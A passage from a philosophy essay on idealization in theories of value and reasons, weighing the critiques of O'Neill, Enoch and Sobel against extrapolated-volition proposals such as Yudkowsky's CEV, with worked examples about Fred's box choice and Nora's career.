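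T = 2π√(L/g),

where L is the length of the cord and g is the strength of gravity. A pendulum one meter long should therefore take about two seconds. Newton knew that no real pendulum fits the description. He wanted to isolate the effect of gravity, which air and friction obscure to a different degree in every real case.

We can find out how much these false assumptions matter. We time a real pendulum, compare the result with the formula, then put air resistance back into the equations and see whether the difference shrinks. The same goes for the ideal gas, whose molecules take up no appreciable space and do not interact. Its pressure P, volume V and temperature T obey the law PV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. The van der Waals equation,

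(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

relaxes both assumptions. The constant a allows for the attraction between molecules and b for the space they occupy, and chemists determine both for each gas by experiment. If we set a and b to zero, we get the ideal gas law back.

Ismael warns that the factors scientists leave out need not be small, and sometimes they leave one out because it would otherwise swamp the rest. Engineering students, for example, learn about machines that lose no energy, although energy loss is the main problem engineers deal with. Philosophers of science once tried to draw general lessons from such cases. Ernan McMullin (1985), for instance, used historical cases to examine what we can learn from a kind of idealization that goes back to Galileo. More recent work, such as Michael Weisberg's "Three Kinds of Idealization" (2007), tends to be pluralist. Ismael thinks most scientists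 also judge each false assumption by its purpose and the details of the case.

*Idealization and abstraction*, a paper on how the two differ in science, describes idealization as a deliberate mismatch between a model and the world, and criticizes earlier accounts for leaving too little room for the difference between idealization and error. O'Neill's test does not distinguish idealization from error. It gives the same result for a planner who assumes for the sake of a calculation that everyone can use stairs and for one who has never considered whether they can. Only the first is likely to correct the plan, because a planner, like a scientist, has to know about a false assumption before relaxing it.

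Laura Valentini held that a theory may idealize background conditions, because we can bring the real ones back later, but should not idealize its subjects. Lawford-Smith replied that we can often relax false assumptions about people too. She argued that Galileo's thought experiment about a frictionless plane idealizes its subject and is no worse for it. Similarly, we can work out what perfectly rational agents should do, estimate how far real people are from perfect rationality, and hold them to a less demanding standard.

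She conceded that this does not always work. For example, if an ideal reasoner can carry out infinitely many steps of logic, a person who manages a hundred steps and a person who manages a thousand are both infinitely far from the ideal. She also admitted in a footnote that she had no formal method for relaxing a standard, and that her proposal is vulnerable if it needs one.

An idealization is much harder to check in a reflective procedure than in physics. We can measure the error in an ideal pendulum's predicted period by comparing it with a real pendulum's period. Comparing the enhanced Fred's choice with the actual Fred's does not measure error, because the procedure is meant to depart from Fred's actual choice when he is mistaken. Fred asked for box A, for example, and the procedure's verdict of box B differs from his request but is right. To measure the verdict's error, we would have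 to see what Fred chooses when the stipulation is true of him.

Sometimes we can make the stipulation true. We open the boxes, and Fred picks B. When we can't, we might try to approach it in stages. An experimenter who keeps polishing a plane can watch a block slide farther each time and estimate how it would move without friction. Similarly, we could tell Fred one fact, then ten, then a hundred, and see whether his choice settles down. But the experimenter can measure the remaining friction and calculate its effect, and nobody can do the same for the facts Fred has yet to hear. He might want box B through the first hundred facts and then refuse it on learning that the diamond is stolen.

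Railton's ideal advisor reintroduces some of the real person, because Lonnie-Plus chooses for Lonnie as he is. But this doesn't show whether we have correctly predicted what Lonnie-Plus would advise. We can check the advice about clear liquids only because we have independent medical knowledge of dehydration.

### Judging assumptions one at a time

McPherson and Plunkett (2023), in *Conceptual Ethics and The Categories of "Ideal Theory" and "Non-Ideal Theory"*, propose that political philosophers stop using the labels "ideal theory" and "non-ideal theory". They observe that philosophers use the labels to mark several contrasts, such as whether a theory assumes that everyone complies with just institutions, whether it ignores what is feasible, and whether it describes a final goal or the steps toward one. They worry that a shared label encourages people to treat reasons for making one false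 assumption as reasons for making the others. They would prefer theorists to state which feature they assume, how much of it, and why.

The amount of idealization can vary greatly, from assuming that citizens know the basics of their constitution to assuming that they know everything. The reasons for idealizing also vary. Some false assumptions just help us learn something more efficiently. Others are part of the theory's subject matter, as in Michael Smith's account of reasons for action. Smith held that our reasons consist in facts about what we would want our actual selves to do if we had more information and did not make certain errors of reasoning. That is a reflective procedure on the constitutive reading, and removing the added information and better reasoning would change what the theory is about.

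McPherson and Plunkett also describe several ways a false assumption can do harm. It may be irrelevant to the question, as in Sen's example that knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world doesn't help us find out which of two others is taller. It may lead to bad advice because reality falls short of the ideal in one respect, which changes what is best in others. Economists call this the problem of the second best. In an example McPherson and Plunkett adapt from David Enoch, the best speed limits for drivers who always obey them could be disastrous for real drivers. A false assumption may also hide the injustice that most needs our attention.

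Critics of the distinction also want a theorist's assumptions to fit together. If we suppose that Fred knows everything a superintelligence knows but has only his present memory and patience, we need to explain why we have enhanced his knowledge so much but not his memory or patience.

None of this counts against O'Neill's distinction, but it shows how much the distinction leaves open. McPherson and Plunkett find the distinction helpful, and they think much of what they say about idealization also applies to abstraction. "Fred knows where the diamond is" and "Fred knows everything the AI knew" are both false of Fred, so a verdict that depends on either involves idealization. O'Neill's test correctly identifies what is false in each case, but we have to decide on other grounds whether the falsehood matters. That includes asking why we should make the stipulation at all, a question Enoch has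 pressed against theories that define value by an enhanced agent's responses. The helper can easily explain the stipulation about the diamond, because it adds one fact, which Fred can confirm by looking in the box, and helps him get what he was asking for. If the helper stipulates that Fred knows everything the AI knew, the helper may still be trying to get Fred what he wants, but Fred cannot confirm the result by looking in a box.

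## Whether the objection applies to openly hypothetical standards

Someone who defends extrapolated volition can reply that it contains no falsehood for O'Neill to object to. A helper who asks what Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was does not claim that Fred knows. "If Fred knew, he would want box B" can be true even if Fred does not know, just as a glass on a high shelf would break if it fell, even if it never falls. Arbital describes CEV in this way, as what people alive now would want the AI to do "if counterfactually" they knew everything it knew. The summary also puts an asterisk on verbs to distinguish these extrapolated wants from the wants people have today. Nearly all humans might want* the AI not to turn them into paperclips, for example, but they might not agree* on the best pizza toppings.

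The conditional "Fred would want box B if he knew" passes O'Neill's test because it holds whether or not Fred knows, so the argument abstracts from his knowledge. Similarly, if the hospital with the twelve risks had said only that patients would choose the first operation if they understood the percentages, it might have been right about every patient, including the frightened man.

But the helper has to decide which box to hand over, and the hospital has to decide whether to operate. Neither can decide from the conditional alone. To get from "Fred would want box B if he knew" to "give Fred box B", we need another premise. If that premise is that Fred does know, it is false, and the argument idealizes after all. We could instead use the principle that what a person would want under the stipulation should guide what we do for him, even though the stipulation is false of him. This principle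 requires no false claim about Fred, but it needs a defense, and calling the standard hypothetical does not provide one.

The strength of the defense depends on what the helper wants the verdict for. What an informed Fred would choose is often good evidence of what would suit Fred, but it is no substitute for his permission if the helper needs it. Suppose a surgeon removes a sleeping patient's appendix because the man would have agreed if he had understood the danger. The operation may have been good for him, but he did not agree to it. Many of O'Neill's examples, such as the poor woman who cannot refuse an arrangement, are about consent, where the hypothetical defense is weakest.

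The defense also assumes that there is a fact about what the enhanced person would want. There is such a fact in the diamond case, because Fred already wants the diamond. It is much less clear that anything about the actual Fred determines what he would want after learning everything a superintelligence knows.

### Why anyone enhances people at all

We could avoid the extra principle by going by what people actually want. This is simpler than *extrapolated volition*, but it leaves no room for mistakes. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a post on a philosophy blog, considers a crude relativism on which an act is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. On this view you can't be mistaken, because disapproving of an act makes it wrong for you. Nobody could make moral progress, and there would be no point in reflecting. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*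 raises the same worry about AI with a thought experiment in which the ancient Greeks instruct a superintelligence to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. We would like to avoid making our own version of that mistake.

People can go wrong about what to value in at least eight ways, and philosophers have used enhancements to correct all of them.

| What has gone wrong | Example | What we must settle besides the facts |
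|---|---|---|
| A false belief | Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. | Nothing, since he wants the diamond. |
| Ignorance of one's motives | A student thinks she loves the law but is trying to please her father. She would quit if she realized this. | Whether her motive discredits the career |
| An argument not yet heard | A man thinks only written promises bind, until someone asks him about a promise to a dying friend. | Whether to give up the rule or make an exception |
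| A fact known but not felt | A smoker can quote the risks but has never seen a cancer ward. | How much a vivid impression should count |
| Weakness of will | A patient wants a bad tooth out but cancels every appointment. | Whether his calm wish outranks his frightened one |
| Circular preferences | A tenant prefers apartment A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay for each swap. | Which preference to drop |
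| Conflicting convictions | A woman thinks it wrong to lie to friends, thinks it fine to praise their bad cooking, and counts such praise as lying. | Which of her convictions to give up |
| A desire one disowns | A man wants his brother's business to fail and wishes he didn't. | Why his wish should defeat his desire |

Only Fred is simply mistaken about how to get something he wants. The man with the bad tooth is perhaps similar, since he wants to be rid of the pain, but he already knows how to do that. In the other cases, the person has attitudes that conflict, or that might change under new influences, and we have to decide which should prevail. Telling the tenant more about the apartments might break the circle, but it might also leave her preferring each one to the next for better reasons.

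The usual examples in favor of enhancement are like Fred's. *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (Jurjako 2026) uses Bernard Williams's well-known example of a woman who wants a gin and tonic and doesn't know that the bartender has filled her glass with petrol. Muehlhauser and crazy88 describe someone reaching for a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. These cases are convincing, but they give us little reason to accept a procedure that also removes the brother's envy.

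Simple cases like the petrol one may not even require an enhanced person. Jurjako reports that his critic Regan Reitsma thinks a theory that relies only on people's actual basic desires can handle it. The woman wants gin, and drinking petrol would not give her that. In the same way, one can say that Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along. The hypothetical agent is useful mainly in harder cases, where there is more room to dispute what the correction should be.

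### The film times and the squash court

Even when we stipulate only that a person has more knowledge, copying the enhanced person's desires can give the wrong answer. In the film example from Muehlhauser and crazy88, the fully informed man does not want to look up the times. If what is good for the actual man is whatever his informed version would want for himself, then looking up the times is not good for the actual man.

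The conditional is still true, since he would not want to look up the times if he knew them. But his reason for looking them up is his ignorance, which the stipulation removes. The same happens to any reason that comes from a lack the procedure fills. A man with perfect self-control would no longer want to keep wine out of the house, and a man who never forgot anything would no longer want a diary.

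Railton's ideal advisor fixes this problem, because A+ chooses for A as A is now. Since A doesn't know the times, A+ would want A to look them up. The stipulation about knowledge is still false of A, but it now affects only the quality of the advice, which doesn't rely on A's knowing anything he doesn't know.

Michael Smith distinguished these two ways of using an enhanced person as the example model and the advice model. In his illustration, which Jurjako retells, a man loses a game of squash so badly that he wants to hit his opponent on the head with the racket. His rational counterpart would walk over and shake the winner's hand. If the furious man follows that example, he will be standing next to his opponent with a racket in his hand and may well hit him. A rational advisor would take his rage into account and tell him to leave the court politely.

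To give the sensible verdict, the repair must also limit the advisor to plans that A can follow with what A knows now, such as "look up the times and then go". Otherwise, since A+ knows that the film starts at 7:40, he might most want A simply to turn up then, which would save A the trouble of looking up the time. But without checking, A can't tell that 7:40 is the right time, and he would arrive on time only by luck. An ordinary advisor can avoid this problem by telling A when the film starts, but an ideal advisor can't because he doesn't exist.

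### Why clean a watch

The advice model explains how to apply an enhanced person's verdict to someone who lacks the enhancement, but not why we should care about that verdict. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) put that question to philosophers who take the constitutive reading.

We can make a watch more reliable by charging its battery or cleaning its mechanism. This makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, Enoch argued, then "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", and we would have no reason to clean anything. Similarly, improving a person before asking what he wants makes sense if his wants are supposed to detect what is already valuable. But on the constitutive reading, his wants make things valuable, so there is no prior value for them to detect.

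Enoch looked for other reasons to enhance desires. One is that enhanced desires give more plausible answers than actual ones. He granted this for the sake of argument, but replied that one could construct many theories that give the same answers, so a theory needs something else in its favor. Another reason, suggested by David Lewis, is that we already reason this way. When we aren't sure whether we would like living by the sea, we try to imagine it in detail, and we trust our wishes more afterward. Enoch thought we do this because we believe, perhaps falsely, that imagining something fully helps us find out how good it is. If so, we treat our wishes as evidence of its value, as we treat a watch's reading as evidence of the time.

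He concluded that most defenders of the constitutive reading face a dilemma. If they go by actual desires, they have a natural reason to, since they want a person's good to be connected to the person as he is. But then they must say that the petrol is good for the woman who asks for it. If they go by enhanced desires, they get better answers, but they have ruled out the obvious reason for enhancing.

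### What the ice cream is like

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replied that there are facts for the enhancement to get right, though they aren't facts about value. Suppose we want to find out which flavor of ice cream someone likes best. We have her rinse her mouth between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and change the order in case her toothpaste affects the first taste. We can run the test double-blind, and nobody has to know her favorite beforehand. The conditions make sense because they show her what each flavor is really like.

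Sobel thinks full information does the same for larger choices. It gives a person an accurate impression of what an option would be like, including how it would feel. Without that impression, she wants the option as she falsely imagines it. A woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing they are incompatible, wants a kind of marriage the two of them could not have. In Sobel's words, informed desires are "more genuinely for their object". This gives us a reason to privilege them without assuming that the marriage is bad for her.

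He also doubted Enoch's suspicion that philosophers had chosen full information to get answers they already wanted. Critics of full-information theories often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want, and someone trying to rig the result would be unlikely to choose a standard whose results are so hard to determine.

As for the connection with the actual person, Sobel pointed out that we seldom feel alienated from a desire just because we would need more information to have it. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and would find it odd to reject the advice as a threat to their own tastes. But people do feel alienated from some of their actual desires. If every actual desire had authority, as Enoch thought the constitutive reading naturally requires, so would the envious brother's wish for the business to fail.

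Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, which starts from the observation that these philosophers rarely let all our actual responses count and instead privilege some of them. He had already pressed this point in 2005 against Donald Hubin, who relied on actual desires but counted only those for things wanted for their own sake. Enoch asked why some desires should count and not others. Sobel has an answer for accurate information, but it is much harder to see how his answer would extend to a stipulation that Fred is kinder, since kindness might change what Fred wants without giving him a more accurate idea of anything. Sobel himself says that an enhancement loses this rationale to the extent that it can't be relied on to give an accurate forecast of the options, and he had argued in 1994 that even full information may be unable to give one.

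His rationale also supports requiring less information than many theories stipulate. He notes that Williams required only that a person have no relevant false beliefs, and Lewis only that the person imagine the options accurately. The taster needs to know what pistachio tastes like, but not what milk cost in 1950.

Another difficulty with the ice cream example is that the taster may always have wanted a flavor she would enjoy, in which case the tasting only helps her find the means to that end. Sobel considers this and replies that Enoch can't use the point, because Enoch also demands a justification for privileging desires for ends. That may be a good answer to Enoch, but others can still raise the point. The tasting may be another case like Fred's, where we can correct the mistake without consulting anyone hypothetical.

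The tasting also differs from most reflective procedures because its conditions are true of the taster. She has rinsed her mouth and is trying the pistachio, so O'Neill could not object that a predicate is false of her. Sobel's other food example, in which a man has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it, is closer to extrapolated volition. We stipulate that he knows how pineapple tastes. This is false when we hand him a slice, but it is true by the time it matters, when he bites into it.

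Suppose a man would love opera after ten years of listening to it. His informed desire is for opera as it really is, so on Sobel's account it has a good claim to authority. But if he is given a ticket to a five-hour performance tonight, he will be bored, because he hasn't spent those ten years listening. An ideal advisor would notice this and might suggest a short comic opera, or no opera at all. So a desire can be based on an accurate understanding of its object and still be a poor guide to what to give someone who lacks that understanding.

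In the summary of a talk, Dorsey argues that critics and defenders have both overlooked the different roles enhancement can play in a theory of this kind. He believes the basic idea of such theories does require enhanced attitudes, but not in the way most defenders think.

### Changing what we mean by value

Enoch allowed that one kind of constitutive theory might escape his argument. Its defenders can admit that people ordinarily think of value as independent of their responses, and propose that we revise this belief. They don't have to show that ordinary practice supports the constitutive reading. Enoch conceded only that such a theory is better placed to explain why it appeals to the responses of an enhanced agent, not that it is true. According to Sobel, this weakens Enoch's conclusion considerably, because Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams had all offered their theories in this spirit.

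Jurjako defends a theory of reasons that can take this route. He holds that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if, in conditions where she is rational, she is disposed to do it on the basis of that fact. He compares reasons with colors. According to an influential argument from the science of vision, colors exist only in relation to creatures that can see them, although we tend to think that grass is green whether or not anyone looks at it. On such a view, something is green if ordinary perceivers would judge it green in normal light. The view includes an enhancement, normal light, that few people find suspicious. If a jacket looks brown under a yellow streetlamp, we can check it in daylight without believing that its color is independent of all perceivers.

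Two of Jurjako's critics doubt his comparison of reasons to color. Attila Tanyi objects that revising our view of color changes little of importance, whereas reasons that depend on our responses might have no authority over us, in which case we would have eliminated reasons without meaning to. Yifan Sun argues that a revision should preserve whatever made the practice worth having, and that in the case of moral reasons this may include their independence from us. Jurjako replies that he keeps a modest notion of rationality, which he doesn't try to define in purely factual terms, so some normativity survives. He also suggests that revision may be unnecessary, citing studies in which ordinary people's moral judgments do not clearly presuppose independent moral facts.

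In his view, enhancement is justified mainly because we need to distinguish appearance from reality, so that a person's judgments about her own reasons can be false. That is a good argument for some standard beyond what she thinks at the moment, but it doesn't establish which one. Normal light works as a standard for colors partly because people spend much of their lives in it and can usually get to it when they need to. A sober hour with the facts at hand is something like normal light for a decision. Nobody has ever known everything an AI knows, so the comparison gives much less support to a standard that stipulates such knowledge.

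### Value itself, or evidence of it

Enoch's watch example is not an objection on the evidential reading. If a person's values are there to discover, we have the ordinary reason to improve the procedure for discovering them, and a false stipulation in it is no worse than a physicist's frictionless plane as long as the verdict is correct. We still have to say what the verdict is evidence of and how we know it is reliable.

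Muehlhauser and crazy88 use this difference to defend CEV. They hold that a definition of value has to work in every case, so one bad case can refute it. That may be too strict, since a good definition of "heap" would leave some piles of sand undecided. But an evidential procedure can certainly be useful despite more errors. A bathroom scale that is off by half a kilogram still helps someone on a diet, although nobody would define weight as the scale's reading. On their account, CEV only has to give an AI enough information about what people value for it to produce what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live".

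Muehlhauser and crazy88 adapt a "parliamentary model" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. We simulate many versions of one person, starting from different times in his life and developing in different directions. We then appoint some of them to a parliament, where they combine their conflicting advice by voting and trading votes. This seems arbitrary as a definition of what is good for him, because it is hard to see why winning a vote among simulated people would make anything good for the actual one. The model is more plausible as a source of evidence. Muehlhauser and crazy88 say they would consider themselves better informed about what they value if they knew how such a parliament had voted.

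They admit that the model has problems. No member will have lived every possible life, so the parliament may misjudge some of them. If most of the simulated lives end in madness, most members of a randomly selected parliament could be mad. The simulated people might also be moral agents to whom we owe something. One reader of the essay asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when few people accept it as the final answer to conflicts between people.

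The evidential defense has a more general weakness. We trust a watch because we can check it against other clocks, but we usually have nothing comparable for an enhanced person's choice, so we may not be able to tell whether the parliament is slightly or badly wrong. Muehlhauser and crazy88 are right that the procedure may be imperfect, but calling it "accurate enough" still requires evidence of how accurate it is.

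Yudkowsky's own remarks do not fit neatly into either reading. In a comment on the essay, he compared the builders of an AI to people writing a chess program. A philosophy student advises them to have it make good moves, that is, wise, well-informed moves that will not turn out to be bad. This does not help the programmers, who need a definition that a computer can apply, such as a move that leads to a winning position. Once they have one, they can start to approximate perfect play, even though no machine can achieve it. Yudkowsky thinks CEV could serve as a similar definition for beneficial AI. But he also wrote that the aim is to find something "close enough to a correct core metaethical structure" to cover what people want, ought to want, or might regret asking for. This implies that there is a correct structure for the procedure to approximate, as the evidential reading holds.

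In chess, the rules determine what counts as winning, so we can tell how good an approximation is by seeing how often it wins. For an AI that acts on CEV, the verdict itself would set the standard, as the rules do in chess. Arbital presents CEV as the "literally optimal" goal for a superintelligence that acts on its own, if its builders can align it perfectly. The builders might regard the verdict as evidence, but if the AI acts on it and nobody can overrule it, the verdict will affect people as though it were the standard. Treating it as evidence protects them only if someone can still compare it with other evidence, including what they say about it.

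### Two questions for each stipulation

A hypothetical standard involves no false claim until somebody uses it, so we have to examine each stipulation together with that use. We can ask whether the verdict depends on the stipulation and, if it does, why the verdict should have authority for people who don't fit the stipulation.

To answer the first question, we work out the verdict with and without the stipulation. Suppose we make Fred omniscient and patient, and he chooses box B. If he would choose it just as firmly after learning only where the diamond is, his omniscience and patience made no difference and we can drop them. The only false assumption left is that he knows where the diamond is, and we can make that true by telling him.

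Removing stipulations one at a time can mislead us, though, because either of two stipulations may be enough to produce the same result. Fred might give up his plan to kill Steve if he hated him less, or if he learned that Steve never did what Fred hates him for. If the procedure stipulates both, Fred still leaves Steve alone when we remove just one, so neither seems to matter. We also have to remove both together, which returns us to the actual Fred, who has the hatred and the false belief and still wants to kill Steve.

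The answer to the second question can depend on what someone proposes to do with the verdict. The man with the bad tooth would have it out if he were calm, but he cancels when he is frightened, so the verdict does depend on his being calm. He was calm last week when he made the appointment, so the stipulation describes him as he sometimes is. That seems reason enough for the receptionist to call to remind him, or to offer him an earlier slot so that he has less time to worry, but it would not justify the dentist pulling the tooth while he is telling her to stop.

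## Knowing more

Stipulating that a person knows more can mean at least four things, each of which includes the ones before it. We might correct one of her false beliefs, or give her all the relevant facts. We might add everything that follows logically from those facts and her own convictions. Or we might suppose that she also knows, as if from the inside, what every life open to her would be like.

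Suppose Nora, who is twenty-four, has to choose between two careers by Friday. A touring orchestra has offered her a job as a cellist, and a college in her home town has offered her a place on a course that leads to hospice nursing. She is leaning toward nursing.

### One corrected fact

Nora is leaning against joining the orchestra because she thinks its contract lasts only one season. In fact the contract is permanent, and she would join if she knew that. This verdict depends on the stipulation that she knows it, but as with Fred and the diamond, we can make the stipulation true, here by showing her the contract.

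As with the stolen diamond, though, a further fact could reverse the verdict. She could learn the truth about the contract from the orchestra's recruiter without being told that most of the orchestra's cellists have damaged their hands by the age of fifty. If learning this would make her prefer nursing again, the verdict favors the orchestra only because the recruiter left it out.

### All the relevant facts

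Theories that require full information tend to add requirements as critics find gaps. Shemmer (2011) traces this process in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. Someone may want a strong drug because she doesn't know its long-term effects, so we inform her about the drug. She may not know the alternatives, so we inform her about those too. She must also be able to understand the information and to reason from it about means to her ends. Finally, to choose between two films, she needs to know how each would affect her, and only someone who has seen them knows that. This last requirement belongs to the fourth grade, so we can leave it aside here.

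It is hard to say which facts are relevant. If a fact is relevant whenever learning it would change Nora's preference, we can't pick out the relevant facts until we know what she would prefer after learning each of them, which is what we were trying to find out. If a fact is relevant only when it bears on something she already cares about, we leave out facts that might lead her to care about something new. Arbital concedes that even "know more" seems complicated and value-laden.

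Giving her every fact may not let us avoid choosing, because some true information changes people in ways they would resist beforehand. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Before reading it he would call the book brainwashing, and afterward he would say it had opened his eyes. He already knows what the book would do to him, so he can't learn which description to accept from more information of that kind.

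People also decide not to know things. Nora's father had Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that usually begins in middle age and gradually destroys control over the body. Nora has an even chance of carrying the gene and has chosen not to take the test. A fully informed Nora would know the result. If she carries the gene, she would want to spend her healthy years playing the cello. If she doesn't, she would want to be a nurse, because she could expect to work for forty years, and her hands might not hold up that long in an orchestra.

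Suppose Nora doesn't carry it, so the verdict is nursing. An advisor who tells her this may also reveal the test result, since she could work out why a fully informed person would recommend nursing. The verdict depends on a fact she has a right not to learn, so we can't give it authority by telling her that fact, as we did with the contract. A considerate advisor might therefore say nothing about the choice.

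Yudkowsky thought that in everyday life we should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, we should accept that. Yudkowsky's reasons were that people extrapolate one another unreliably and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He did not apply the same rule to an AI, which he thought would need different precautions.

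### Replacing a person's picture of the world

Nobody could tell Nora every relevant fact by Friday, or even in her lifetime. Yudkowsky's comment on the essay by Muehlhauser and crazy88 describes a method that separates a person's values from their beliefs and replaces the beliefs with the AI's, so Nora wouldn't have to learn anything. The AI needs a model of the person accurate enough to predict their mistakes, for example that a thirsty man will drink a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. Once the AI's beliefs replace the man's, the model predicts that he would choose water, because the AI knows about the bleach and the man values water.

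We can write this in the notation of decision theory. On the standard account, a person chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value,

V(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s),

where *s* ranges over the ways the world might be, P(s) is how likely she thinks each one is, and U(a, s) is how much she would value the result. Yudkowsky's method replaces her P with the AI's and keeps her U.

This works only if the AI can tell P and U apart, and a person's choices don't always reveal the difference. Suppose Nora refused to join a string quartet last year. Playing in it would have been worth 4 units to her, but she worried that it would break up. Two models explain her refusal equally well.

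| | Chance she gives to a breakup | What a breakup would cost her | Value of joining, on her beliefs | Value of joining, if the AI puts the chance at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is pessimistic about the quartet | 50% | 10 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| She dreads breakups | 10% | 50 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4 − 10 = −6 |

Both models predict that she will refuse. After the replacement, the first predicts that she would have joined, and the second predicts that she would have refused even more firmly. The AI draws opposite conclusions from the same behavior, depending on whether it treats her reluctance as a belief or a value.

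The AI could ask Nora what she thought the chances were, or study her brain. That would help if she had an estimate of the chances and a separate attitude to breakups, but perhaps she just had a bad feeling about the quartet. Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written its goal into a slot. We could give the robot more knowledge without changing its goal. But we could also read the goal directly, so we would hardly need to ask what a better-informed robot would want. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot, and that our beliefs, values and habits of thought are mixed together.

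Some values also depend on false beliefs. Suppose that Nora wants to please her dead father, who she believes is watching her. If the AI's world model contains no watching father, the AI has to drop her wish or replace it, either with a wish to honor his memory or with a wish to do what he would have approved of. He always wanted her to play the cello, so this choice affects the verdict. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on AI alignment, describes a related difficulty. It treats human values as functions of highly abstract variables, and this abstraction makes it hard to direct an AI at them.

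Yudkowsky presented the separation of values from beliefs as a supposition, and he expected an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy. He also doubted that we could extract consistent values from such a model by changing one part and running it forward. The method is most convincing in cases like the bleach, where the mistaken part is obvious.

### Everything that follows

We can know a rule without knowing what it implies. Most people would understand an offer to pay them $200 if the 10,000th decimal digit of the square root of 2 is even, but few could say whether they would be paid. A logically omniscient person would know, because she knows every consequence of what she knows. No human has enough time or computing power for that, but we can often help someone know one particular consequence. If Nora's pay, rent and loan repayments imply that she will be in debt by March, we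 can show her the arithmetic and she can check it.

The consequences of her convictions are a harder case. Nora was drawn to nursing partly because she thinks people should go where they are most needed. She also knows that forty good applicants competed for her place on the course, and that the orchestra has been looking for a cellist for two years. She has never applied her principle to these facts. If she did, she would see that it favors the orchestra.

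She might then join the orchestra, or realize she wants to nurse even if nobody needs her in particular, and drop the principle. Logical omniscience rules out keeping the principle, the facts and the plan together, but it doesn't settle whether the principle or the plan should go.

Carlsmith makes this point more generally in discussing the view, associated with David Hume, that facts alone can't tell us what to want for its own sake. If that is right, even a person who knows all the facts still has to settle conflicts among her values. Nora's verdict at this grade depends on how she settles them. Someone who stipulates only that Nora knows more, and then reports that she would choose the orchestra, has added an assumption about how she would settle them.

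### What every possible life is like

Nora could know all this without knowing what it is like to sit with a dying stranger or to perform music well for a large audience. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that defining a person's good by her fully informed preferences is "unworkable", and much of his argument concerns knowledge of what experiences are like.

The argument, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 summarize it, relies on the claims that we can judge some lives only by living them and that living one life can leave us unable to experience another without bias. If the enhanced Nora nurses for forty years and then starts again as a cellist, she will still remember the hospice, so she won't learn what it is like to be a cellist who has never seen anyone die. Sobel thought amnesia was the most plausible way around this. The enhanced Nora lives one life, forgets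 it, lives the next, and so on. At the end she gets all her memories back and compares the lives.

One of Sobel's four objections, which he called "too many voices", is that Nora has many enhanced versions because people's outlooks change over time. The version based on her at twenty-four may recommend the orchestra, while the version based on her at fifty recommends nursing. We need either a reason to pick one version or a way to combine their advice. Combining it means weighing a strong preference at twenty-four against a milder one at fifty, which is much like weighing one person's interests against another's. We could suppose that fully informed versions would all agree, but that is a substantial claim that needs an argument.

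Amnesia causes a different problem when it ends. The enhanced Nora suddenly recalls the nurse's life and the cellist's, but recalling a life isn't the same as living it. A woman of fifty may remember thinking at fifteen that a certain boy was the most interesting person alive, but be unable to recover what she saw in him. The enhanced Nora has far more to recover, and regaining so many memories may give her an outlook very different from the one she had in any of the lives. She may then be unable to judge those lives properly.

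She might also go mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but Sobel's objection can be extended. Perhaps anyone enough like Nora to set a standard for her would go mad under this treatment, in which case nobody who fits the stipulation could set that standard.

Finally, the enhanced Nora might conclude that the actual Nora would be better off dead. Some lives may really be that bad, but Sobel worried that the enhanced Nora would be biased. Having known a far richer life, she might see an ordinary one as we would see our own after a severe brain injury. We would feel the loss so strongly that we might misjudge how good the remaining life was for the person living it.

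Yudkowsky suspected that this last objection comes from loss aversion. People judge outcomes relative to their current situation, and they mind a loss about two to two and a half times as much as they like an equal gain. Since experimenters can exploit this to produce circular preferences, he thought that any procedure for extracting consistent values would have to replace such comparisons with judgments of the outcomes themselves. The enhanced Nora would then see a good life for the actual Nora as good, rather than as a terrible fall from her own. This answer is reasonable if Nora's dislike of loss is a distortion. But she may also believe that losing a great talent really is worse than never having had one, and the correction could remove that belief along with the bias.

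He also doubted that living a life always puts us in a better position to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would rather judge the predicted experience by his present values. That gives the right answer about heroin, but forty years of nursing would also change what Nora wants. If she judges everything by her values at twenty-four, she can't discover that she had undervalued the work. To let her learn from nursing but not from heroin, we need a way to tell insight from addiction, and knowing what both lives are like doesn't provide one.

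### A parliament of Noras

The parliament of simulated selves that Muehlhauser and crazy88 adapted from Bostrom avoids some of these problems. The different versions of Nora vote and trade votes, which addresses the "too many voices" objection. No member has to live through every life, so none needs amnesia, and Sobel's two objections to amnesia no longer apply. Muehlhauser and crazy88 admit that the objection about being better off dead may still apply, because the members who had lived best might pity the actual Nora so much that they voted against her living at all.

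The parliament's verdict also depends on how we allocate seats. Suppose that most simulations in which Nora stays near her mother lead to nursing, and most in which she moves away lead to music. If we start sixty simulations near her mother and forty elsewhere, the nurses will probably have a majority, and reversing the numbers would probably give the musicians one. Unless we have a reason to prefer one mixture, our arbitrary choice of starting points decides the result. We could weight members by how likely Nora is to become each of them, but that would favor the life she is likely to lead anyway, when she wanted help deciding whether to lead it.

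Trading also requires choosing what happens if the members don't reach a deal. In Bostrom's original version, each member then has an equal chance of becoming dictator. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed with Thomas Cederborg that this default can give disastrous power to members who truly want to harm the others.

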